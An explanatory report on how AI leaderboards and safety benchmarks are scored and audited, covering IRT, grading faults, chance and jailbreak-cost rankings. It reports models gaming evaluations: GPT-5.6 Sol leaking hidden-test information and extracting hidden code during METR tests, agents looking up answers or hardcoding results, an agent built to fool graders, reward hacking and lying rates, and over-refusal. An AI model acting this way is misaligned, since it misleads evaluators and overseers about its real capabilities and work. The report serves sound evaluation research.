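As early as 2021, researchers asked how IRT should change language-model leaderboards, and much of the work since has used it to shorten existing benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied IRT to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, using a program that chose each question based on the model's previous answers. On three of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of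 the eight.

The same method can flag an unusual pattern of failures. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an improbable record, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious during a test, only on their weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. The check caught 90% and 97% of these runs, at a setting that also flagged 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% when the models were told to be cautious on every question, because they then resembled models that are always cautious.

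### Informative questions and important ones

Selecting test questions by how much information they add to the ranking can exclude questions that matter greatly to users. Suppose a question asks about a fatal combination of drugs, and 95% of models correctly warn against it. A test that selects for information would probably skip this question, although a hospital would want to know whether its model is among the 5% that don't give the warning.

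Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all the models got the same result, since these can't reveal differences between them. That is the right choice for a ranking, but if every model gave dangerous instructions in reply to the same request, anyone planning to use one of them would need to see that result.

Low discrimination can also have more than one cause. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that a question has a flat curve when even some high-ability models fail it. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may expose a weakness that even generally capable models can have. IRT gives the question little weight in both cases, so someone has to read it to find out which explanation is right.

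The weights can be unstable, because leaderboards have far fewer models than human exams have candidates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and estimated each question's discrimination separately in the two halves. On one benchmark, the 25 most discriminating questions in the first half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

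An evaluator can still use IRT to shorten the part of a test that ranks systems, while giving every system the full set of high-severity questions. Those questions also need repeated runs, because a single run usually can't distinguish a model that always refuses a dangerous request from one that refuses it nine times in ten. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per model and question, so the two models would usually have the same entry in their data.

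## Audits of leaderboards: cheating, faulty grading and chance

Repeated runs and item statistics both rely on the grader's marks. If the grader passes an agent that cheated, or fails to run and the score is left at zero, repeating the test will usually repeat the mistake. To find such faults, someone has to read the agents' logs, check the tasks or recalculate the scores.

### One model with three scores

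METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

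METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task doesn't allow. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Sol's result depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

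| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (95% confidence interval) | What it assumes about the tasks Sol cheated on |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Sol would have failed all of them without cheating |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Sol would have done as well on them as on similar tasks |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Sol would have solved all of them without cheating |

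An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops the four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates put the model's horizon below, at about and above 20 hours, respectively. If cheating had been impossible, its success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

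Leaving the attempts out overstates ability if a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. That suits a company that wants working software, because a program that merely passes its tests is useless to it. It is less cautious when the purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerously capable, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating. METR was partly assessing whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol could not, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication,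 though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

Sol's rank also depends on how cheating is treated. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Counting cheating as success favours models that cheat. METR can only fail the attempts it detects, so counting cheating as failure favours models that hide it well. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A cheating rate also depends partly on the test, because the wording of the tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats.

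### Full marks without solving a task

*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports on an agent that Berkeley researchers built to exploit eight agent benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, it scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs. These results show that an agent built to fool the graders can score highly, but they don't show that the agents on public leaderboards cheated.

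Evaluators can close many of these loopholes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an automated system that looks for exploitable flaws in a benchmark and repairs them. On benchmarks without a fatal design flaw, it reduced the share of tasks that an agent could exploit from 100% to under 10%.

Evaluators can read the logs of ordinary agents to find out what they do. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. To pass the tests on two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their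 programs instead of calculating them.

Eight cases is a small number, but looking up an answer is one of the easier kinds of cheating to see in a log. Some agents on AssistantBench also gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of searching as the task required, and a correct guess leaves much less evidence.

The logs also showed that some failures were not entirely the agents' fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent had encountered an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway.

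AssistantBench required agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control program around the model) required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and lost points because the grader treated the explanation as an answer. AssistantBench also prohibits guessing, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes lost points by withholding a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence.

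Kapoor and colleagues also found agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. A success rate counts this error the same as a harmless failure.

### Graders that don't run

Kapoor and colleagues published their logs, which allowed an outsider to find mistakes in their leaderboard, HAL. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated scores and costs from the public files of HAL and τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Liu found four faults without running any agents.

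| Fault | How it arose | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing grades | τ-bench grades a conversation only if it formally ends, and one scaffold often stopped before that point | Accuracy of 0.30 instead of 0.43 |
| Doubled costs | The software logged some model calls twice, in two layers, and added both | 70 of 134 runs listed at exactly twice their cost |
| Grader's actions in agents' logs | The grader carried out the reference solution in the same environment, which added those steps to the agent's record | 68% of 2,334 records |
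| Unstable re-grading | New versions of τ²-bench applied different criteria to old runs or misread their files | Changes of +2.5 to −82 points |

The missing grades had the clearest effect on a comparison. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both a benchmark-specific scaffold, Tool-Calling, and a more general one, Generalist. On the 41 tasks that used the airline's database, Tool-Calling led by 13 points. A reader could conclude that general-purpose agents are much worse at this work.

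But the grader had graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and only 51% of the Generalist's. The grader runs when the agent hands the customer to a human or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before the customer could reply, so the grader didn't run and HAL recorded a failure. When Liu replayed the agents' actions and graded every run by the benchmark's own rule, the 13-point gap became a tie. The Generalist had trailed with eight of the nine models, and after the regrading it trailed with seven. Of the 351 pairs of individual runs, 48 changed order.

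The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it is weaker evidence that the Generalist did the work well. Most of the improvement came from tasks that require no change to the database, which the rule passes if the agent leaves the database alone. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. General scaffolds may still reduce accuracy on other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that specialised scaffolds won 9 of 12 comparisons on one scientific benchmark and 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs, and Liu didn't re-grade those.

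The software logged some agents' calls twice, which doubled their reported costs and made the other agents look cheap by comparison. The leaderboard lists one run at $149.98 that actually cost $74.99. Both prices are believable, so a reader has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The third fault affects people who read logs to find out how an agent behaved. In 58 records, the agent used no tools, but its log contained the complete reference solution. These records are from the airline tasks, so they don't affect the log findings on AssistantBench and the two scientific benchmarks.

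Re-grading is meant to keep old results comparable with new ones, but even a correct change can alter a ranking. When τ²-bench announced a fix to its banking grader, Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Changes to the airline criteria reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the telecom tasks, the re-grading program identified runs without a simulated customer by looking for one exact agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt their test environment without some of the tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, but the program printed the new scores without reporting an error.

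HAL's maintainers reproduced the three faults in their leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's report, which is strong confirmation that the faults are real. They added warnings but left the archived scores and costs unchanged. Liu's first audit mistakenly used a rule that missed 73 graded runs, and Liu later published a correction. The audit covers only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such faults are. Liu suggests, among other things, publishing the share of runs that the grader scored. This would take almost no work, and an entry such as "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would warn readers not to trust the comparison.

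### Tasks that reject good answers

A grader that runs as intended can still apply a bad test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 with engineers' help to avoid unfair ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a re-examination of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

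Some tests required details that were not in the task description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used a different name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI chose to audit, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no honest repair could pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the best published score at the time, 80.9%. Small differences between leading models' scores would then be weak evidence of differences in their ability to repair software.

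Models trained on the solutions benefit from these faults because they may have memorized the unstated details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this setting, but the task didn't mention it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A model that hadn't memorized such details might write an equally good repair and fail.

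OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate team of engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

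The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By OpenAI's two counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 8 to 14 of every 100 in the benchmark. Some of those passes may have been good fixes that happened to meet an unfair test, but others could reflect lenient tests or memorised solutions. Lenient tests favour systems that produce incomplete work, while strict ones favour systems that happen to make the same choices as the original programmer.

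### Removing the flagged tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

A model made these judgements, and some are wrong. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major faults it reported, and at least partly agreed with 91%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor also read the agents' logs, the reviewers fully agreed with 23 of 25. In a separate check, a version of the auditor found 14 of 21 faults that the makers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently decided to fix.

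Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the rankings. The table shows five systems on SWE-bench Verified, each combining a scaffold with one or more models.

| System | Original place and score | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 1st, 79.2% | 1st, 84.1% | 1st, 90.8% |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 3rd, 78.8% | 3rd, 83.6% | 3rd, 90.3% |
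| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5th, 76.8% | 7th, 81.3% | 13th, 87.5% |
| Warp | 11th, 75.6% | 15th, 79.7% | 4th, 88.3% |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15th, 74.8% | 14th, 80.0% | 7th, 88.0% |

The top three kept their places under both rules, but Warp fell four places under one and rose seven under the other. An auditor's decision about which faults are serious enough to remove can therefore change the ranking, as can the choice of a penalty for errors. Wang and colleagues recognise that a developer could exclude tasks selectively to inflate a score, and they published the effect of each rule instead of a corrected leaderboard.

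The largest changes in rank matter less than they appear to, because a handful of tasks can move a system several places. With all flagged tasks removed, only 0.8 points separate fourth place from fifteenth.

### The luck in first place

With gaps that small, chance can also decide the order. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would favour different systems. The top system is likely to have been lucky with the sample as well as good, so its score tends to overstate its ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

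Suppose 20 models would each solve 75% of all possible tasks of a given kind. On a test of 500 such tasks, each model's score would typically differ from 75% by about 2 points through chance. If the models' results varied independently, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 78.6%, even though the models are equally good. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which reduces the effect.

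Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, with some tasks appearing more than once, and ranked the systems again. For SWE-bench Verified they did this 5,000 times. Each time, they compared the score of the system in a given place with its score on the full test. If *m* is the number of tasks in each draw and *N* the number in the benchmark, the correction for that place is

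√(*m*/*N*) × average of (score on the draw − score on the full test)

The square root adjusts for the greater role of luck in a smaller set of tasks.

SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.90 points, to 78.3%, and the third-placed system's score by 0.60 points, so the gap between first and third shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third system in 26.4%.

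Xu and colleagues also calculated a range of plausible places for each system that includes at least 80% of its results. For both leaders, the range is first to sixth. They then put systems whose ranges share at least one place into the same tier. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 systems, or 29 if each range has to include 99% of the results. Systems in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the test has too few tasks to show which is better.

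| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected score | Systems in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the leading tier had more than one system. The correction to the first-place score was above 1 point on seven benchmarks and was largest on the two with 50 tasks. Halving the expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

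To check the correction, the researchers ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The correction for a single benchmark is not precise to two decimal places, since other ways of sampling the tasks put the correction for SWE-bench Verified between 1.12 and 1.20.

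These estimates account only for chance in which tasks a benchmark contains. They use the published result for each task and leave out variation between runs, which can be large for agents. The uncertainty about which system is best is therefore probably greater than the tiers suggest.

When many systems compete, the top score tends to owe something to luck, and a developer who enters many versions of a system has more chances of getting a lucky score. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points. Some of the seven may have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence that they were.

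### Can a ranking survive bad scores?

A leaderboard can rank systems correctly even when its scores are wrong. If faulty tests lower every system's score by five points, the ranking doesn't change. Wang and colleagues' results give some support for trusting the order, since removing flagged tasks added almost 12 points to the leading SWE-bench Verified scores without changing the top three. On Terminal-Bench 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the Codex scaffold also stayed first under both rules. Liu accepts that leaderboards still work as rough guides, because none of the four faults changed which generation of models was stronger. The correction to τ²-bench's banking grader reversed only 4 of 136 pairs.

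But the argument works only for faults that affect every system about equally. Missing grades hurt one scaffold and hardly affected the other, and memorized solutions help only the models that memorized them. METR's results for Sol suggest that cheating is at least as uneven. Removing faulty tasks can also affect systems unequally. On Terminal-Bench 2, removing every flagged task moved one system from 11th to 4th and another from 5th to 12th.

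The stable top three on SWE-bench Verified is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores from the same runs. A system that had been lucky on the remaining tasks kept the benefit of that luck. Xu and colleagues' draws suggest that the third system could easily come first on a new set of tasks.

Despite these problems, a large gap between two systems can still reflect a real difference if the grader treated both alike and neither gained much from cheating or remembered answers. Rankings among the leading systems are much less reliable. Someone choosing among the top 13 systems on SWE-bench Verified has little reason to prefer first place to sixth on score alone, and would do better to compare their costs and the kinds of mistakes they make.

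## What safety leaderboards count as failure

Many safety tests give an AI system harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, and the grader checks whether the system helped. The usual score is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the system helps with, so lower is better. A reply such as "I can't help with that" earns full marks on many of these tests, though it earns nothing on most tests of knowledge or skill.

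Unlike plain accuracy, which favours systems that guess, the harmful-compliance rate favours systems that refuse. A program that declines everything gets a perfect score on it, as it does on the error rate. To detect such a program, an evaluator also has to measure over-refusal, or declining harmless requests.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Suppose an evaluator gives three invented systems 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

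| | Harmful requests it helps with | Harmless requests it refuses | Mean score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict system | 10 (1%) | 300 (30%) | 0.845 | 0.820 |
| Lenient system | 40 (4%) | 30 (3%) | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Program that refuses everything | 0 (0%) | 1,000 (100%) | 0.500 | 0 |

The useless program ranks first and the lenient system last when harmful compliance is the only measure. Both combined scores reverse that order. They use the share of harmful requests refused, *a*, and the share of harmless requests answered, *b*. The mean, (*a* + *b*)/2, still gives the useless program half marks. The harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which NOHARM's main score applies to precision and recall, is zero if either share is zero. HiveTrace's *Methodology* uses the harmonic mean to rank guard filters, which screen messages for harmful content, so a filter that blocks everything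 scores zero.

Both formulas leave out how much harm each kind of error does and how rare harmful requests are, as does subtracting a false-alarm rate from a detection rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the strict system helps with 1 harmful request and refuses 29,970 harmless ones. The lenient system helps with 4 and refuses 2,997. The strict system therefore prevents 3 harmful replies but refuses 26,973 more harmless requests, or about 9,000 for each harmful reply prevented. That could be worthwhile if the harmful reply would help somebody make a biological weapon, but hardly anyone would accept that many refusals to prevent a tasteless joke.

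### HELM Safety: an average of five tests

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard that scores every model on the same five safety tests. At the time, evaluators of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018.

Three of the tests, including HarmBench, consist of harmful or adversarial requests. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes another, which has 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. The third, described in Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, has 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. The fourth test, BBQ, measures social bias.

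The fifth test, XSTest, covers over-refusal. It contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, along with similar prompts that are unsafe. According to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, this mixture reveals both excessive caution and unsafe compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the following scores from the October 2025 version, where 1 is the best possible score. The developers have since released newer models.

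| | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Anthropic Red Team | BBQ | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
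| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The average is the plain mean of the five scores. On the four tests other than HarmBench, every model averages between about 0.95 and 0.98, so the overall ranking mostly follows the HarmBench ranking, with the gaps between models shrunk to about a fifth of their size. Grok-4 scored 0.40 on HarmBench, which a reader would not guess from its respectable average of 0.84. Stanford AIMS now marks SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest as saturated, meaning they no longer separate the leading models.

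Averaging by test also gives prompts unequal weights. One prompt in SimpleSafetyTests affects the average about ten times as much as one in Anthropic Red Team, because SimpleSafetyTests has about a tenth as many prompts.

HELM Safety does penalize a program that refuses everything. If about half of XSTest's prompts are harmless and the program gets no credit on BBQ, where it has to choose an answer, it would score 1 on each of the three tests of harmful requests, 0.5 on XSTest and 0 on BBQ, for an average of 0.70. That is below all six models in the table, but only 0.14 below Grok-4. Milder overcaution lowers the average very little. On the same assumption about XSTest, a model that refused a fifth of its harmless prompts would lose 0.02 from its average, and a 0.10 improvement in its HarmBench score would offset that loss.

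### AILuminate: grades relative to other models

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gives grades instead of an average. Its AILuminate test covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to defamation, and the official version uses 12,000 private prompts per language. Other language models check whether each reply violates a written standard.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades a model by comparing its share of violating replies with that of a reference, made by combining the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below assumes a reference that violates the standard in 2% of its replies, or 240 out of 12,000.

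| Grade | Rule | Violating replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of replies | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |

One system can give three times as many violating replies as another and still get the same grade. Grades this broad are defensible because a finer ranking could easily reflect chance. MLCommons acknowledges substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the judging models and variation in a system's replies.

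All the grades except Excellent also depend on how good the reference is. If small open models improved and the reference's violations fell to 120, a system with 300 violating replies would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. MLCommons warns that a system with a good grade is no riskier than the reference models within the tested hazards, but is not necessarily free of risk.

MLCommons's overall grade counts only violations, so a system that refused everything would be graded Excellent. The grade also ignores severity. Financial advice without a disclaimer and help with a weapon of mass destruction each count as one violation. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, so readers can see where a system's violations are concentrated.

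### Honesty tests and evasive answers

Evaluators who measure honesty have to decide how to score a model that avoids the question. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "no comment" would therefore score 100% for truthfulness. For this reason, TruthfulQA separately rates whether each answer is informative, and the same model would score 0% for answers that are both truthful and informative.

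MASK, a 2025 benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests for lies rather than misconceptions. It prompts a model about a fact in neutral terms to establish what the model believes, then prompts it again in a situation that pressures it to say something else. MASK counts a statement that contradicts the model's stated belief as a lie and puts evasive replies in a separate category.

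A ranking by the share of lies favours models that evade. Suppose that, in 100 situations, one model tells the truth 70 times and lies 30 times. Another tells the truth 10 times, lies 20 times and evades the other 70. The second model ranks higher because it lied in 20% of the situations rather than 30%, but it lied in two-thirds of the cases where it gave a straight answer. Whether evasion is a fault depends on the situation. A company's chatbot may be right not to discuss a confidential merger, but a customer who asks whether a product is safe needs an answer.

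### The cost of breaking a safeguard

These tests mostly measure how systems respond to a fixed set of prompts, but a person with harmful aims can try again with a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested how well four models withstood such attempts.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first made each request ten times without a jailbreak, and counted it as a failure if the model complied at least once. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5, the weakest model, with 15, or about 4%.

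The researchers then prepared 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random from known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They tried every attack on all four models, starting with a few requests per field and continuing only with attacks that worked on at least half of those requests. An attack that reached the final stage and succeeded on at least 75% of a field's 72 requests counted as a "universal jailbreak". The early screening probably removed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen of eight requests.

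| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI ranks the models by the cost of breaking them because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Counting successful attacks can also mislead, since ten of them may be slight variations on one idea. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that an attacker who fails with one model is likely to try others, so the cost of breaking the weakest available model matters.

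The simplest cost estimate divides the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more elaborate estimate of what a careful attacker would pay:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

The more elaborate method adjusts for near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. It puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $206, compared with $24 under the simple method. Cyber is Grok's cheapest field to break under the simple method, but under the elaborate one it is the most expensive of the four fields in which the researchers found a universal jailbreak. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

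The estimated cost of an attack depends on what the developer charges for using the model as well as on the model's safeguards. A developer that doubled its prices would double this cost without improving its safeguards. But prices can't explain the main result here, because the models rank in the same order by number of successful attacks, which doesn't depend on price.

### What the 75% threshold leaves out

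An attack that works on 53 of the 72 requests in a field adds nothing to these totals, while one that works on 55 counts fully. A model that many attacks could break 70% of the time would therefore share first place with a model that never failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's total is zero even though it complied with one cyber request without being attacked. An attacker with a single question needs only one answer, so they do not need a technique that works on three-quarters of all requests.

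The threshold suits the leaderboard's purpose of finding reusable techniques instead of lucky one-off successes. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and the models stayed in the same order. They also report each model's average success rate across all attacks, which includes the partial successes that the threshold excludes.

The totals are probably also too low because the automatic grader misses some successful jailbreaks. In a human check of 600 replies, it had missed 23.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 61% and wouldn't count. The corrected totals for Grok and Gemini would then be higher. Human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 replies from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the grader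 missed none in that sample.

The grader checked whether a reply was detailed, relevant and in line with a list of harmful content, but not whether the instructions would work. A confident but useless recipe can therefore count as a safety failure. Experts disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were, because similar questions come up in legitimate work. On these requests, the leaderboard counts an answer as a failure and a refusal as a success, even though a chemist might judge the answer harmless.

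The ranking also gives no weight to over-refusal. Claude Fable 5's service correctly blocked all the unmodified harmful requests before the model could reply, but a service that blocked every message would do equally well. The cost of a jailbreak doesn't show how many ordinary chemistry questions a filter turns away. The design favours developers who put several layers of filters around a model, as FAR.AI intends, but also those whose filters are too broad.

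Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they produced a similar number or more on Grok 4.5. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons could reasonably call Grok 4.5 safer, but it looks no better or worse when jailbreaks are counted across all fields.

### Gray Swan's seventeen separate tests

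The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers a much wider range of failures. It has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models, and its main page doesn't combine the results into an overall rank. Some tests measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Others cover reward hacking, flattery, manipulative design and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page.

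| | Best reported result | Worst reported result | What the percentage means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | Share of cases in which one of up to 15 attacks succeeded |

These figures come from Gray Swan and from iAfrica, a news site that relayed a TechCrunch report. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places on reward hacking, while two Google models led on prompt injection, so leading one safety test doesn't guarantee leading another. Google's best and worst results belong to different models, which shows that a developer's name is a poor guide, not that any one model is both excellent and terrible.

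Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes some of the models in the tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favouritism. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 64.7% on the same test.

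An overall score would first have to reconcile the units. On chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁵ ≈ 0.19

A score of 1.4% on the chemical test and 19% on a test that allowed 15 attempts could reflect equally strong defences. Averaging the published percentages would give the prompt-injection test more influence on the ranking simply because it allows more attempts.

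Missing results also make it harder to compare models across tests. Gray Swan has tested 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on reward hacking, and it lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. If a leaderboard averaged whatever results each model had, a developer could gain from having no results on the harder tests.

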